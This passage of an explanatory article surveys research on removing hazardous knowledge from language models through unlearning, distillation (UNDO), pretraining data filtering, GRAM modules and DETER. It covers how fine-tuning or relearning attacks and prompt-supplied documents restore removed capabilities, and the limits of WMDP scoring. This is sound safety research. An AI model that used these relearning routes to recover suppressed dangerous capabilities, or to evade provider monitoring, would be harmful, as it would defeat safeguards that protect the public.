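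Lee and colleagues chose this score because two models can behave alike and still differ in what they have stored. In one experiment, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Korean was the capability to be removed, so they trained the reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's next-token probabilities in both languages, until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. After this, the bilingual model's outputs gave no sign that it had learned Korean. Yet when they trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned the language much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The same thing happened when the capability to be removed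 was multiplication and division.

### Training a copy on the unlearned model's outputs

The third model in that experiment suggests a remedy. A developer first applies an unlearning method such as GradDiff, RMU or MaxEnt (which pushes the model's predictions on forget-set text towards pure guessing). The developer then uses distillation, training a new model that starts from random weights to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs on ordinary unlabeled text. The new model learns to behave like the unlearned one without inheriting the weights in which the target may survive. In the language and arithmetic tests, distilled models relearned the target far more slowly than models that had only been unlearned, and sometimes almost as slowly as the reference model.

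Starting from random weights means paying for most of the training again. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to discard. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, if a weight is 0.50 and its noise value is 0.20, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or about 0.21. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights. Distillation then repairs the copy until it regains at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the retain set, or until the training data runs out.

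A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower but the repair takes more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute that retraining took and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That is still a lot of compute for a commercial model, but many developers already distill large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run, and they could do the unlearning just before that step.

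UNDO's results were less impressive on a realistic target. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B and used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions related to dangerous biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. UNDO slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar tradeoff. The researchers suspect they trained too little, since the distillation text amounted to 0.015% of the model's original training data.

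Distillation also copies the unlearned model's mistakes. In the arithmetic test, RMU produced a worse starting model than MaxEnt. The RMU model had 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on the target, while the MaxEnt model had 80% and 1.3%. The copy distilled from the RMU model was also less robust. If an unlearned model still gives the 73 seconds when asked about "the disaster of January 1986", its copy can learn to do so too. The procedure makes forgetting harder to reverse but doesn't extend it to phrasings that the first step missed.

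### Leaving the text out of training

Filtering the pretraining data avoids having to remove knowledge later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents that accompany WMDP's biology questions, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The stronger of their two filters removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. The weaker one did the same in the main stage of training, but in a final stage on higher-quality text it kept flagged documents that a classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, labeled harmless. The whole filtering pipeline used less than 1% of the training compute.

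The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. The filtered-out knowledge was also hard to train into them. After 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of threat-related text, they still had less of it than the unfiltered model, whereas earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text, much as RMU does. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

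Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models, one with and one without the documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy.

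### The filter needs a specification too

A filter uses keywords or examples to identify documents that teach the target. A filter made from accounts of the Challenger disaster might list "O-ring" and "booster" as keywords. It would then remove a harmless engineering manual on booster seals but keep a diary entry that mentions the shuttle exploding a little over a minute after liftoff. O'Brien and colleagues used performance on WMDP as their target, and say they did not try to settle where the boundary of dangerous knowledge lies.

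Chen and colleagues found a related problem when they compared classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of the harmful content, did best on their test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller classifier fine-tuned on labeled examples scored 0.94. But when they used Sonnet as a second check on documents the small classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than the one trained on unfiltered data. The test documents were answers that language models had written to WMDP and MMLU questions, which evidently differ from real web pages. Chen and colleagues also suggest that a prompt may convey a subtle definition of harm less well than labeled examples do.

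Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to reduce the loss of harmless text by filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighboring subject to keep. A classifier marked medical words and phrases, and the training program replaced them with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict them. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, became as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents made it only as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. For the same effect on medicine, filtering tokens also reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

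Rathi and Radford describe their classifier as a proxy. It detects medical knowledge, whereas the developer wants to remove whatever text makes the model more capable in medicine. The two can differ. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. Filtering also became much less effective when the researchers randomly changed a few of the classifier's labels. A stricter threshold partly made up for poor labels but also removed more ordinary text.

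*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a method that relies less on complete labels. GRAM adds a small removable module to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on text labeled as virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the general weights learn only part of the time. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned specifically about virology. The researchers scored the result by finding the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted the subject's text equally well. With half of the data labeled, that point was 85% of the way through training for filtering and 60% for GRAM. Much of the 60% reflects knowledge of general English, so it doesn't mean that the model kept 60% of its virology. GRAM probably does better because, once labeled examples have made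 a module specialize, the model also stores similar unlabeled material there.

GRAM therefore extends an incomplete list by using what the model has learned to group together, which may not match what the developer had in mind. It is still an early experiment. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that the company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The filters developers use now are often coarse. For instance, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

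### Suppressing the target during training

Filtered documents can also serve as examples of what not to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data, then took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of them after every 50 training steps. The table shows their results for models with about a billion parameters. The second column shows how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model does. The other columns show how much higher each model's loss on correct answers was than the unfiltered model's before the attack.

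| Method | Tokens needed to undo it | Medical questions | Biology questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.10 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filter | 0.23 million | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filter, then RMU | 0.15 million | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| Document filter with DETER | 2.09 million | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Before the attack, RMU appeared to have removed the most medical knowledge, but undoing it took hardly more text than undoing token filtering alone. Undoing DETER took about 20 times as much text as token filtering did. DETER's advantage was smaller on medical questions, where the models trained with DETER and with token filtering performed equally well after a longer attack.

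These amounts are all tiny. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of what the model had trained on, and far less than the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. The results probably differ so much because the two studies measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by adapting to their style and vocabulary, which doesn't necessarily help it answer a question about a particular virus. The studies also used different models, subjects and training data, so neither figure is a general estimate of how long filtering lasts.

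### What a test score measures

Most of these studies measure dangerous capabilities with WMDP, a multiple-choice test. Its questions cover weapons-related knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself, so that researchers can publish them. A high score shows that a model has some of the background knowledge, but making a weapon would also take planning, practical laboratory skill and the ability to correct mistakes, which the test doesn't measure.

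The standard test doesn't measure knowledge very cleanly either. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They had stopped training their unfiltered model when it reached 50%, so the test could barely have distinguished its knowledge from this trick. They dropped every question that three other models could guess from the answer options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version, with 1,076 questions, which presents each option separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second version, but somewhat above chance on the 868-question version.

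Another of their experiments shows that scores can be misleading. They trained filtered models on biology documents that Claude had rewritten to be false, expecting this to suppress the real knowledge further, but scores often went up. False documents can't have taught the models the right answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models became familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

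Open-ended questions leave less room for guessing. Rathi and Radford asked their models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering made the answers at least ten times less correct, and one answer was that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Filtering whole documents reduced correctness less. Open-ended questions are closer to what a user would experience, but explaining a symptom is still easier to test than carrying out a long project.

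The most direct test of what people can accomplish with a model is an uplift study. Researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary resources, such as web search, then compare how far each gets with the same task. For weapons, they have to use harmless substitutes or test parts of the task separately, so the results need interpretation. Companies' public statements are often cautious for this reason. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" significant help to people with basic scientific training. The filtering and distillation experiments described here measured text prediction and answers to questions, so they don't show how much less a person could achieve with a filtered model.

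### Relearning as a test

Relearning tests can reveal knowledge that a model has stopped showing. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) gives typical figures for Zephyr-7B after unlearning with NPO. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 26%, about what guessing would give. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 60 samples from the forget set, accuracy rose to 63%. With the paper's protective method added, it reached only 36%.

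The result depends on what text the attacker trains on. Training on the forget set can teach a model facts it had never learned, so some improvement is expected even after perfect removal. Unrelated text gives a cleaner test because any knowledge that returns must already have been in the model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that training on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model unlearned with RMU. Similarly, retain questions brought back some of the facts JensUn++ had removed, and Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking.

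When the attacker trains the model on the target knowledge, comparing it with a reference model shows how much of the improvement is new learning. Suppose an unlearned model needs 200 training steps to answer half of the questions about the Challenger disaster, and a model that never read about it needs 2,000 (these numbers are invented). The unlearned model has probably kept some of the knowledge. If both need 2,000 steps, this test gives no reason to think it kept any.

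A failed relearning attack still doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a better or longer attack may recover it. Lee and colleagues stopped after 500 steps. Roland and colleagues allowed about half a million tokens and warn that more should partly restore the removed subject, even in models trained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues call their own attacks a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. A successful attack is equally hard to interpret if it is long enough, since any capable model can learn a subject from enough text. Researchers can instead measure how much training it takes to restore the capability, compared with how much it takes to teach it to a model that never had it.

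### Knowledge with more than one use

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that even removing exactly the intended knowledge wouldn't give developers reliable control over capabilities, because much dangerous knowledge is also useful. The facts that help someone attack a computer network also help others defend it. In their view, unlearning is much better suited to privacy, where the target is a particular piece of data.

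Better filters can't fully solve this. A more accurate classifier could tell an accident report from a manual on rubber seals, but the manual also explains why cold seals fail. Roland and colleagues accept that when two capabilities overlap enough, no method may be able to separate them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares two filters for removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The weaker filter dropped only the biology articles, while the stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The stricter filter catches more of the biology in other fields' articles, but a developer would presumably like to keep those fields.

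Barez and colleagues also warn that a model may rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge it kept. Judith Resnik's case is a simple example. As Cooper and colleagues argued about pictures of Spiderman, even retraining from scratch can't rule this out.

How often this happens should depend on how well a model reasons, but there is little evidence on this. Rathi and Radford and Roland and colleagues found that filtering became more effective as models grew, in studies that went up to 1.8 and 5 billion parameters respectively. Rathi and Radford caution that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from a few that a user supplies.

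Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data.

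### Supplying the missing knowledge

A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and gave models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models had not learned the subject in training, but they answered well by using the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this. No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

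Removing the 73 seconds from a museum guide's memory would accomplish little if the guide had web search, since it could look the number up. O'Brien and colleagues reply that in such cases the model adds little, because the user could have searched too. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so when the useful information is spread over hundreds of technical papers, because people use these models to find, combine and explain such information.

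Roland and colleagues give a different reply in a LessWrong post. If a model has to learn virology from documents in its prompt, the provider can see those documents and intervene before it gives a dangerous answer. The attacker also pays for processing millions of extra tokens. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which gives a monitor more to detect. Both points assume that the provider runs the model, since nobody monitors a downloaded copy.

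Rathi and Radford found that, after refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. This goes against the worry that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. The filtered model could apparently recognize medicine as unfamiliar, but it was worse at telling branches of medicine apart, so a developer who wanted it to discuss neurology but not infectious disease might have trouble.

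### Making misuse more expensive

Supporters of removal can argue that even partial removal helps, because an attacker who gets past the model's refusals and classifiers would find less knowledge to extract. To reduce the harm to legitimate users, a provider could give the public a model without advanced virology and give vetted laboratories one that has it. GRAM makes this cheaper, since a single model with four modules can run in 16 configurations.

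For models that anyone can download, the case for removing dangerous knowledge depends on how much work it takes to put it back. The process needs little computing. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and they concede that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could easily run thousands. They think the main obstacle may be getting good training data. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than these harmless substitutes, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

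Even a modest obstacle could stop people who lack the skill or patience to get around it, and they may be the ones a chatbot would have helped most. But if the model can be downloaded, one skilled person can retrain it to restore the capability and publish the new weights for everyone else.
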